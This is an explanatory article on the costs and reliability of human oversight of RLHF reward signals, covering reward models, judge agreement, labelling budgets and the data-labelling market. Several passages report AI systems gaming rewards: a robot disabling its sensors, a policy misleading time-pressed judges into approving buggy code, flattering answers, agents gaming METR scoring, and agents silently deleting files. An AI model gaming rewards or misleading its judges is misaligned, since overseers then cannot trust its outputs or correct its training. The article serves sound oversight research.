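# Human Oversight of Reward Signals: What It Costs and What Human Judges Can Tell

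## What a reward signal is and why people must keep checking it

A reward signal is the number that a training process gives to an AI's output. Reinforcement learning, the family of training methods built on such numbers, changes the AI so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. Developers of the leading chat assistants rely on it. The designers' goals influence this kind of training only through the reward, so a wrong reward produces wrong behaviour, and it often takes a person to notice. Human oversight of reward signals is the work of checking these numbers and correcting them where necessary.

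### How a reward shapes behaviour

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the method with the example of a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. At each moment the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random, so the temperature swings. Over many trials, training strengthens the choices that led to reward, until the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The rule for what to do in each situation is called the policy.

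With a language model, the policy is the model itself, the situation is a prompt, and the choice is a whole written answer, which usually gets a single reward. The model has already learned to write from a vast body of text, so it does not start from random behaviour. Training then has the model generate answers to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that answers like the higher-scoring ones become more likely. The score is the only feedback the model gets at this stage, and nobody shows it a correct answer.

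The thermostat's reward is easy to write down because a thermometer measures what people want, but no instrument measures whether an answer is helpful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the first large demonstration of training from human comparisons, gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function. Writing a reward for language is even harder. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different AI models, and asks which is better, with no answer key to check against. One person panicking about tomorrow's presentation may want warmth, while another would want three blunt sentences. A designer could write a rule that rewards polite phrases, length or cited sources,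 but each rule would reward some answers that nobody wants.

Training tends to find ways to raise the reward without doing what the designers wanted, which is called reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no messes. The robot can get the full reward by disabling its own vision. The reward is then given exactly as specified, so nothing has malfunctioned. The obvious fix is to reward the robot for each mess it cleans up, but then it can get more reward by making messes first.

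The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as training that shifts a policy towards outputs that score highly but serve the designers' aims less well than before. The broader definition also covers a policy whose score rises while its real quality stays the same, which anyone paying for the training will want to know about too.

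### The RLHF loop

People can often recognise a good answer even when they cannot define one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds a reward from that ability. A person could score every output, but reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of trial and error, and Christiano and colleagues judged that scoring it all directly would take too much human labour. RLHF therefore uses people's judgments to train a model that scores outputs in their place.

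1. The current policy writes two or more answers to each prompt in a set.
2. Human judges compare the answers. Each recorded verdict that answer A is better than answer B is a preference label.
3. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those verdicts. Usually it is a language model with a small added component that turns a prompt and an answer into one number.
4. The policy answers many more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind more probable. A penalty on drifting far from the starting model normally holds this step in check.
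5. The changed policy writes fresh answers, judges compare those, and the loop starts again.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI applied this method to its GPT-3 model to produce InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Lambert, the team used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Developers of leading models now train them in many rounds, and RLHF is one part of a longer process.

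A reward model that works early in training can fail later if step 5 is skipped. Christiano and colleagues tested this with Atari video games by gathering all the labels at the beginning of training. On Pong, a simple table-tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same volley went on forever. The labels came from a program that read the game's true score, so human error cannot explain the failure. The reward model had learned from early play, and training then led the policy into kinds of play that no label covered. The more strongly a policy is trained against such a reward model, the worse its real performance can become.

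Checking a reward once is not enough, mainly because successful training changes what the policy produces. A reward model can be accurate about the outputs that people have compared and wrong about the outputs that the policy produces a week later.

### Turning comparisons into a number

Judges supply verdicts of the form "A is better than B", while reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends on the two scores:

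P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Here exp(r) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72. Dividing 7.39 by their sum, 10.11, gives 0.73, so the model gives a probability of about 73% that a judge will prefer A. Equal rewards would give 50%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Chess rating systems similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to calculate the odds that one beats the other.

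The predicted chance that a judge will prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 give 73%, just as rewards of 2 and 1 do, so a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself, and no point on the scale marks an answer as good enough. If a training log shows the reward for one prompt rising from 1 to 2, the reward model predicts that a judge would prefer the new answer to the old one about three times in four, but both answers may still be bad.

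Engineers fit the reward model by penalizing it on each preference label. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. In the worked case, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average penalty over all the labels, so surprising verdicts affect the scores more than expected ones.

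The formula allows for disagreement, since it gives B a 27% chance of winning. But it also assumes that the chance of an upset shrinks toward zero as the gap between two answers grows, and people misread or press the wrong key on easy pairs too. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. This corrects for slips that are equally likely to favour either answer, but not for a mistake that most judges share. If judges regularly favour the longer answer whatever its content, a reward model that fits their choices well will give longer answers higher scores, and this will not show up as an error under the formula.

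The single hidden score is a simplification, so some information about what people want is lost before training begins. Lambert points out that people's preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how a question is framed, and can be circular on complex matters. If judges mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences.

### Three rewards and the two gaps between them

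*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "reward". The true reward is what the designers want, such as a correct program. The human reward is what a human judge, usually working alone and short of time, would give. The training reward is what the training process actually gives, typically the output of a reward model.

One of their experiments illustrates all three. A language model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. The true reward was 1 if the program passed every unit test for the problem. A unit test runs the program on one input and checks the result, and each problem had 34 of them on average. The human reward came from students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of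 2.4 tests per program, all simple. The researchers therefore imitated such judges with a training reward that was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

It imitated the human verdicts well. Its correlation with them was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the correlation between two human judges was only 0.63. The true reward matched the human verdicts less well, at 0.49. After training, human approval of the programs had risen by 14.3 percentage points, but their correctness had barely changed.

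Errors can arise between the true reward and the human reward, as when a judge approves a program with a bug that the judge's simple tests did not reach. They can also arise between the human reward and the training reward, as when the reward model gives a high score to something a judge would have rejected on sight, because no labeled example resembled it. Fresh labels on the policy's current outputs help when the reward model mispredicts its judges. But more labels from the same judges, working in the same conditions, will not help with a bug those judges cannot find, since even a perfect reward model would copy their mistake. To catch such a bug, judges need more time, more expertise, or assistance.

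Agreement between a reward model and its judges is therefore evidence about only one of the gaps, though it is the easiest figure to compute. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Even if a reward model agrees with its judges 90% of the time, the judges may be wrong.

In mathematics and programming, developers increasingly replace human verdicts with a verifiable reward, which an automatic check computes by running tests or comparing a final answer with the known one. This removes human judges' mistakes from the signal, but the training reward still differs from the true reward because the check measures something narrower than what the designers want. Wang and colleagues observe that a check on the final answer gives the same reward to a careful derivation as to a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning. A person still has to find out which of the two the training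 is producing.

### Scalable oversight

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues named the general problem "scalable oversight" and listed it among five practical problems in AI safety. It arises when designers can evaluate what they want, but doing so takes too much time or effort to do often. For the cleaning robot, the real objective might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training relies on signals that are easier to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. The paper suggested combining a few careful judgements with many quick approximations, including a model trained to predict the reward. RLHF, which two of the same researchers helped to demonstrate at scale a year later, is a version of that idea.

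The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since shifted. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising AI systems that may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Under this definition the judge might never reach the right verdict, whereas under the 2016 one enough time would have been sufficient. One of the paper's examples is a group of people without medical training who must get sound medical advice from a language model, with no doctor or textbook to consult.

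The older meaning of "scalable oversight" still applies. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report that AI now writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They argue that the volume of output could overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. The term is best understood to cover both a shortage of human attention and a shortage of human ability.

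### What judges cannot see, and what their time costs

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) warns that when an AI's abilities exceed the judge's, unreliable feedback can reward misleading or flattering answers that merely look good. But even a judge who rates every output correctly sees only behaviour. Suppose one policy states what is true and another agrees with whatever the user believes. Whenever the user is right, both policies give the same answer and earn the same reward, so no number of preference labels on those cases can distinguish them. Their answers differ later, when a user is wrong and the second policy agrees anyway.

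*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that ruling this out would require overseers to know everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs, and always be correct in endorsing those outputs. The paper treats that as an ideal. Its more modest target for research is feedback on a single output that is as good as if the judge had understood all the AI's reasons for it. An ordinary preference label, which records that one output looked better than another, falls well short of even that target.

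Judgements also take money and time. Lambert estimates that a typical contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, and much of the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and supplier settle what they want. The time needed for one judgement depends on how closely the judge has to look. In the 2017 experiments, a contractor needed three to five seconds to compare two clips of a second or two each. Wen and colleagues allowed ten minutes for one short program, over a hundred times as long, and their judges still approved programs that did not work.

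## Estimating what human feedback costs

A developer can estimate the bill for human feedback before ordering any of it:

cost = number of judgements × minutes per judgement × hourly pay ÷ 60 + recruitment + checking + delay

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) includes an estimate of what it would cost to have people do the tasks it sets for AI agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a browser. The tasks involve turning information found on the web into documents. The researchers estimated that a person would need about three hours for each of the 110 tasks, so the whole set would cost $4,950 at $15 an hour. That total excludes the hiring platform's fees and assumes one person per task, so assigning two people to each would double it.

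### What drives each term

How long a judgment takes depends mainly on how much the judge has to read. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) had 21 people judge 100 chat items each and then explain their reasons aloud. In *Counsel* (2026), reviewers read the full record of an agent's work and ruled on errors that AI judges had flagged in it. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) gave experts the heavier job of reading an agent's source code and records, then deciding which of two ways of testing the agent was better. The table prices all of this work at $100 an hour, so the costs differ only because of time.

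| Judgement | Average time | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chat item, verdict only (*PERSONAJUDGE*) | 57 seconds | $1.60 |
| Chat item, with reasons explained aloud (*PERSONAJUDGE*) | about 6 minutes | $10 |
| Agent's record, τ-bench tasks (*Counsel*) | 20 minutes | $33 |
| Agent's record, data-analysis code (*Counsel*) | 30 minutes | $50 |
| Two ways of testing an agent (*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*) | 68 minutes | $113 |

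Pay tends to rise with the time a judgment takes. Almost anyone can say which of two chat answers is friendlier, but judging medical advice takes medical training, as The Verge's feature on the training-data industry, *Feeding the machine* (2025), points out.

Checking a label can cost more than producing it. In the procedure that *MAADBench* (2026) prices, one person takes 35 minutes to label an agent's record, and four others then spend 20 minutes each verifying the labels. The total is 115 minutes, 80 of them spent on checking, or about $38 at $20 an hour. Other teams limit how much they check. For *OSReward* (2026), three people judged each record, and two senior reviewers discussed only the records on which the three disagreed. A program had already removed runs that had frozen or been blocked by websites. The whole job still took roughly 800 hours.

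Estimates of the hours this work takes can be far too low. *AgentHorizon* (2026) needed 850 recordings of people doing long computer tasks, which were originally estimated to take 1,960 hours. The stages the supplier reported add up to about 6,080 hours. The paper attributes the overrun to extra rounds of review, but review cannot be the whole explanation, because designing and recording the tasks alone took 3,400 hours, more than the entire original estimate.

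Recruitment includes finding people and training them to judge. The experts who compared ways of testing agents each had a two-hour training session with five practice cases. This adds about 4% to the hours of someone who goes on to judge 40 cases, but about a third to the hours of someone who leaves after judging five.

### A worked budget

Suppose a training run has 1,000 steps. At each step the policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts. The run produces 1,000 × 64 × 16 = 1,024,000 outputs.

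Quick human labels cost an estimated $1.30 each, a figure that a later section compares with the price of AI labels. At that price, judging every output in the run costs about $1.3 million. For a judge paid $30 an hour, $1.30 covers a little over two and a half minutes, so the estimate suits short chat answers. If each output needs ten minutes from an expert paid $100 an hour, one judgement costs $16.67 and judging the whole run costs about $17 million.

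The delay may be harder to accept than the cost. Each step would need about 171 hours of expert time, which a hundred experts working simultaneously could finish in 1.7 hours. But training cannot take its next step until the scores are in, so 1,000 steps would take more than 210 eight-hour days, with expensive computers idle for most of that time.

Labelling 20,000 outputs once, at $1.30 each, costs $26,000. A reward model trained on those labels can then score the other million outputs without anyone waiting for human judgments. This cuts the cost of human labelling by 98%, which is a strong economic case for letting a learned model stand in for people. Even at the expert's price, 20,000 labels cost about $333,000. Neither total includes recruitment, checking or a second round of labels.

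### Labels that go stale

A second round of labeling is often necessary because labels become less useful as the policy changes, as in Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment. Suppose the early policy gave short answers, some with obvious errors, and judges taught the reward model to prefer the answers without errors. By step 600, the policy writes long answers with plausible citations, some invented. The early labels contain almost no information about how to tell real citations from invented ones.

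A team with money for 20,000 labels could instead buy five batches of 4,000 during the run. The judging costs the same, but the team needs trained judges available five times, and each time it must either pause training until the labels arrive, which leaves computers idle, or continue without them. If it continues and the labels take two weeks, they describe a policy that is two weeks old, which makes them less useful.

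How often to relabel depends on how quickly the policy changes. A team can tell when to relabel by having people judge a few hundred current outputs and comparing their verdicts with the reward model's predictions. At $1.30 each, 200 judgements cost $260, far less than training against an outdated reward.

### Long agent tasks

These estimates all assume that a judge can assess an output in minutes, but agents now do work that would take a skilled person days. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon, defined as the length of task, in human expert time, at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

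Suppose that reviewing such work takes a tenth of the time needed to do it, though no measurement supports this assumption. One judgement then takes 2.7 hours and costs $270 at $100 an hour. Judging every output in the example run would cost $276 million. Collecting 20,000 labels for a reward model would be cheaper, but it would still take 54,000 hours of expert time and cost $5.4 million, compared with $26,000 for chat answers.

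The real share could be higher than a tenth. In *AgentHorizon*, designing and recording a task took four hours, and the first round of review alone took 1.7 hours, about 43% as long. At that share, judging one 27-hour task would cost about $1,150. Those reviewers were building a benchmark and had reason to be unusually thorough, so 43% may be too high for routine labels. Still, the comparison suggests that the $270 estimate is not pessimistic.

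Reviewing an agent's work is difficult partly because a reviewer cannot safely check only the final output. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people do not reliably catch errors this way, since an agent may, for instance, have silently deleted files along the way. They add that agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A policy can therefore produce 27 hours' worth of human work in far less time, while the reviewer gets no faster.

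The price is also likely to rise. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. If that continued and review still took a tenth of the working time, judging a task at the limit of a model's ability would cost about $2,700 by late 2027. Developers can limit this cost by training on shorter tasks, but then the model's longest work would go unjudged by humans.

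The figures above apply to work that a program cannot check, such as a market analysis. A program can check the answers to METR's own tasks, but the evaluations still require people. METR makes about 1,000 runs to evaluate a model, flags those in which the model may have gamed the scoring, and has several people review the flagged runs. In theory the runs should take about a day, but the evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of this review and partly because the software breaks.

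### The market for expert judgement

No good statistics exist on what AI developers spend on human-made training data. *Feeding the machine* reports rough estimates from investors and people in the industry of over $10 billion for 2025, with about five companies spending the vast majority of it. The total covers many kinds of training data, so the amount spent on judging outputs must be smaller.

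Hourly pay varies widely. The same feature puts pay at Surge AI, one of the largest suppliers, at around $30. Mercor, a company founded in 2023 that recruits professionals to produce and grade training data, claims to pay an average of $95, according to *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*. The $100 rate for an expert in the worked budget is close to that average. The top rate in the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) is far from typical.

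In July 2026, The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported from financial documents that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had announced "$500 million annualized revenue" in September 2025. The two numbers can both be right, because annualized revenue scales up a short recent period to a full year and so, for a fast-growing company, is well above what it has actually earned. The same caution applies to Handshake, a jobs site for graduates that now supplies experts to AI developers. Two people familiar with its finances told The Information that its annualized revenue from AI training had reached nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January.

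Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. A budget based only on experts' hourly pay therefore leaves out the vendor's share. If the expert receives two-thirds of the price, an expert paid $100 an hour costs the buyer $150. The $17 million in the example becomes about $26 million, and the $270 judgement becomes $405.

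Buyers who need specialists for a full working week cannot infer from the size of a company's network that they are available. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes Mercor's network as more than five million experts "getting paid" to train AI models. But Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times feature republished by The Star. That is about $133 each per day, or less than an hour and a half of work at the claimed average rate.

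About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of AI models, so a few customers can change the whole market. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March. *Feeding the machine* notes that Appen, an Australian data-labelling company that got 80% of its revenue from five technology firms, has lost 97% of its peak market value. Mercor is now trying to sell to ordinary businesses as well. A developer risks losing trained judges when another customer leaves, and then having to recruit again.

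### From rating answers to writing rubrics

The work these companies sell has changed. After ChatGPT appeared, developers mostly paid people to rate chatbot answers. These ratings are a crude signal, and models learned tricks from them, such as telling users they had made an excellent point. Verifiable rewards then produced large gains in mathematics and programming. Most professional work cannot be checked automatically, so developers began paying professionals to write down what a good result contains.

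The resulting list of criteria is called a rubric. *Feeding the machine* gives an example from an OpenAI medical benchmark. For a question about an unresponsive neighbour, an answer earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. Workers said refining one rubric can easily take ten hours or more. People in the industry say developers order tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run.

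At $100 an hour, a ten-hour rubric costs $1,000, as much as 60 ten-minute judgements, but it can score any number of answers to its prompt. If an AI model applies the rubric at negligible cost, the rubric becomes cheaper than expert judges once the policy has written more than 60 answers. In the example run, where the policy writes 16 answers per visit, that happens on the fourth visit to the prompt. The saving depends on the expert having chosen the right criteria and the AI model applying them correctly. Rubrics also save money only if training uses each one many times, since 20,000 of them would cost $20 million at this price, more than having experts judge every output in the example.

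Developers also buy simulated workplaces in which agents can practise. *You Could Be Next* (The Verge and New York Magazine, 2026) describes one kind of project, in which teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers role-play a fictional company, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. They produce a hundred or more emails, spreadsheets and presentations. A second team then looks for tasks in this setting that the model fails, and writes rubrics and ideal answers for them.

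A rubric criterion such as "check for a pulse" still applies when the policy's style changes. But a rubric goes stale once the policy reliably meets every criterion, because all answers then get the same score and the prompt provides no further training signal. Some developers therefore accept rubrics only for problems that the current model fails. Such problems get harder to find as the model improves, so the hours per usable rubric tend to rise.

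### How working conditions affect the judgements

The more than 30 workers interviewed for *You Could Be Next* describe work that is less stable and more rushed than budgets often assume. One of them, Katya, joined a project in which hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and criteria. Her managers paused it two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. In an essay that Longreads excerpted, a screenwriter named Fowler reported being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". Each closure wastes the time people spent learning the instructions, and judges who expect a closure have little reason to learn them well.

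Tight time limits can lead experts to submit chatbot-written work. On one Mercor project, managers cut the time allowed for a task from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. A retail expert hired to find requests that AI models fail at responded by switching off the monitoring software and asking chatbots for help. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written. Data companies forbid this because they sell verified human expertise, and their employees describe filtering out AI-written work as a constant struggle. The buyer may pay an expert's rate for a chatbot's work and train on it as if it were human judgement.

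These accounts come from workers who agreed to talk to journalists, so they cannot establish how common such shortcuts are. But they do show a problem with the cost formula. Another Mercor worker, Chris, feared removal for being slow, so he stopped the timer while he read instructions and worked unpaid whenever he ran over the limit. The logs then record less time than the task took. A manager who uses those logs to set the next time limit will set it too low, and the next judges will have to rush, work for free or cheat.

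## Measuring how reliable the human judges are

Money spent on labels is wasted if the judges cannot tell good outputs from bad ones. A team can test its judges with items whose answers it already knows, items with planted errors, items shown twice, and items given to several people. These checks usually cost little compared with the labelling. But each misses some kinds of error, and a judge can do well on all of them and still be wrong.

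### Items with known answers

The simplest check is to include questions whose answers the team has already decided. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, recruited only judges who got at least nine right on a test of ten pairs in which one answer was easily better. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used an even cruder check, a pair of identical answers, to catch judges who reported a difference because they weren't reading.

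Easy items catch people who click at random, but they cannot show whether a judge can tell two fairly good answers apart. The 468 online workers who scored AI answers for *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) were given attention checks, yet their scores still agreed poorly, at 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Harder items are more informative. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) cite an average human score of only 75% on comparisons that Anthropic had published to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

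A known answer also depends on the judgment of the person who wrote it. When a question is partly a matter of taste, a judge who fails it may just disagree with the researchers, and a team that dismisses everyone who fails will end up with judges who share its opinions.

### Planted errors

A planted error is a fault, such as an invented source or a bug, that the team puts into an otherwise convincing output. The share of these outputs that judges approve is an estimate of the judges' false positive rate, which is how often they approve bad outputs.

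Anthropic's researchers wrote an item of this kind about US presidential elections. In one answer, the assistant admits that it does not know and suggests a web search. The other answer is fluent and detailed, but it gives the number of electors as 270 and the votes needed to win as 250, when the real numbers are 538 and 270. The reward models that Bai and colleagues had trained scored the fluent answer much higher. Similarly, their human judges often preferred answers containing broken web links, although one click would have shown that a link did not work.

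A team has to mix in sound outputs too, because a judge who rejects everything will catch every planted error. It also needs enough planted errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If a judge catches 15 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 53% and 89%. With 75 out of 100, the range narrows to between 66% and 82%. The result covers only the kinds of error the team planted, and a trained model may produce others that are harder to spot.

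### Repeated items

Showing a judge the same pair of answers twice tests whether their preference is stable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. Ten people is a small sample, but because of this result the researchers used only the strong preferences when they tested models.

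When a judge sees the same pair of answers a second time, the order should be reversed. Otherwise a judge who always picks the answer on the right will look perfectly consistent. In the data collected for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the second answer won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, though stronger models may have happened to write more of the second answers.

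*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a cheaper test of consistency that doesn't require judges to repeat comparisons. If a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the judge made at least one mistake or changed criteria. The test requires the judge to have compared all three pairs.

Combining ratings does not always cancel out the judges' inconsistency. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistency in two public datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm rating of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. These are extreme cases, but in the harm dataset 16.7% of the ratings on equivalent requests differed by more than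 30 points. The less consistent half of the judges rated content about 13 points less harmful than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent judges changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Nobody has yet shown that removing them produces a better reward model, and some of those judges may simply be more lenient.

A judge who makes the same mistake every time can still pass this consistency check, and so can one who has misunderstood the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will consistently judge informativeness instead of helpfulness.

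### Several judges per item

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It can be high by luck. Suppose two judges each mark 10 outputs in 100 as harmful, and they agree on 88 of the 100. If they had marked outputs at random at those rates, both would have said "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "harmful" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so chance alone would give 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

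kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For preference labels, where each answer wins about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so raw agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5. On scales with several steps, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

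Kappa can fail when nearly every item gets the same verdict. Two people checking material for *PairPref* (2026) marked all 400 stated preferences as still valid. Raw agreement and the agreement expected by chance were both 100%, which makes the kappa formula divide by zero. A team should therefore report raw agreement alongside kappa.

A project should also calculate agreement statistics before removing any labels. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the raw labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Kappa rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept only the three most similar labels for each item and dropped items where even those three were far apart. It rose to 0.878 after they also dropped items whose average was a tie. Only the 0.489 reflects how reliable the judges were, because the increases came from filtering rather than better judging. The same caution applies to the kappa of 0.890 that Wang, Zeng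 and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* after similar filtering.

### Agreement in well-known datasets

Agreement among judges has been modest since the early days of RLHF. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had people compare summaries of online posts. *Safe RLHF* (2023) tested whether judges agree more when they rate helpfulness and safety separately. The kappas in the table are approximate and assume that each answer wins half the time.

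| Source | Who or what was compared | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Paid judges with researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (InstructGPT) | Judges who supplied the training labels | 72.6% | 0.45 |
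| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (InstructGPT) | Judges who supplied none | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues (Anthropic) | Researchers with paid judges | about 63% | 0.26 |
| *Safe RLHF* | One overall question | 61.7% | 0.23 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Helpfulness alone | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Safety alone | 66.5% | 0.33 |

The tasks differ, so comparisons between rows are rough. Still, the InstructGPT figures suggest that screening judges may not make them agree more. OpenAI screened the judges who supplied its training labels with a test, but they agreed with one another less than a group that had not taken it.

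Anthropic's figure of 63% agreement between its judges and researchers, from about 320 examples, partly reflects how the judges were chosen and instructed. Bai and colleagues selected them mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) connects such choices to what a developer thinks judges are for. Disagreement with the researchers is a fault if judges stand in for the designers, but it may be the reason for hiring them if they are an independent source of evidence about what is good.

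### When disagreement is not a mistake

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined pairs of answers where judges had opposite preferences. These made up 39% of one dataset and 24% of another. In one case, the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the judges chose between replies of 356 and 53 words. The researchers sorted a sample of the disagreements by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second, while factual or other errors contributed to only 14% and 24%.

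Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained the standard way, on majority labels, favoured one answer about as strongly when judges were divided as when they agreed. The models' scores therefore hide the disagreement. If 30% of users want blunt answers and the rest want warm ones, a majority vote can favour warmth on every item. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting under-represents some social groups in this way.

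Judges sometimes disagree because the question is poorly defined. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset of harmful and harmless answers, reports that its judges and researchers disagreed about whether a factually wrong answer counts as harmful. Replacing its overly simple criteria raised agreement by about 15%. The *Safe RLHF* figures suggest that splitting one vague question into two clearer ones also raises agreement.

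When judges disagree on an item, asking them to judge it again helps to show why. If individual judges change their answers, the split was probably noise. If each judge gives the same answer again, they either want different things or read the instructions differently, and the team has to ask them which. Discussion can also expose plain mistakes. In the summarization project, researchers agreed on between 65% and 80% of pairs when they judged alone and on about 95% when they discussed them, though some of that gain may have come from politeness.

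### Random error and shared bias

Random error weakens a preference without reversing it. Suppose 70% of careful judgements would favour answer A over answer B, a margin of 40 percentage points. If a random quarter of the labels flip, A's share becomes 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 60%, and the margin falls to 20 points. For any fraction e of flipped labels:

observed margin = true margin × (1 − 2e)

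So e = 0.25 halves the margin, and e = 0.5 removes it. The random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a margin half as large with the same reliability takes about four times as many labels. In the worked budget, the cost of quick labels would rise from $26,000 for 20,000 labels to $104,000 for 80,000.

An error rate of a quarter is not extreme. If two independent verdicts are each wrong with probability e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². The 68% repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* corresponds to e = 0.2. Anthropic's 63% agreement between researchers and judges corresponds to about 0.25, assuming both groups made mistakes equally often and had the same preferences.

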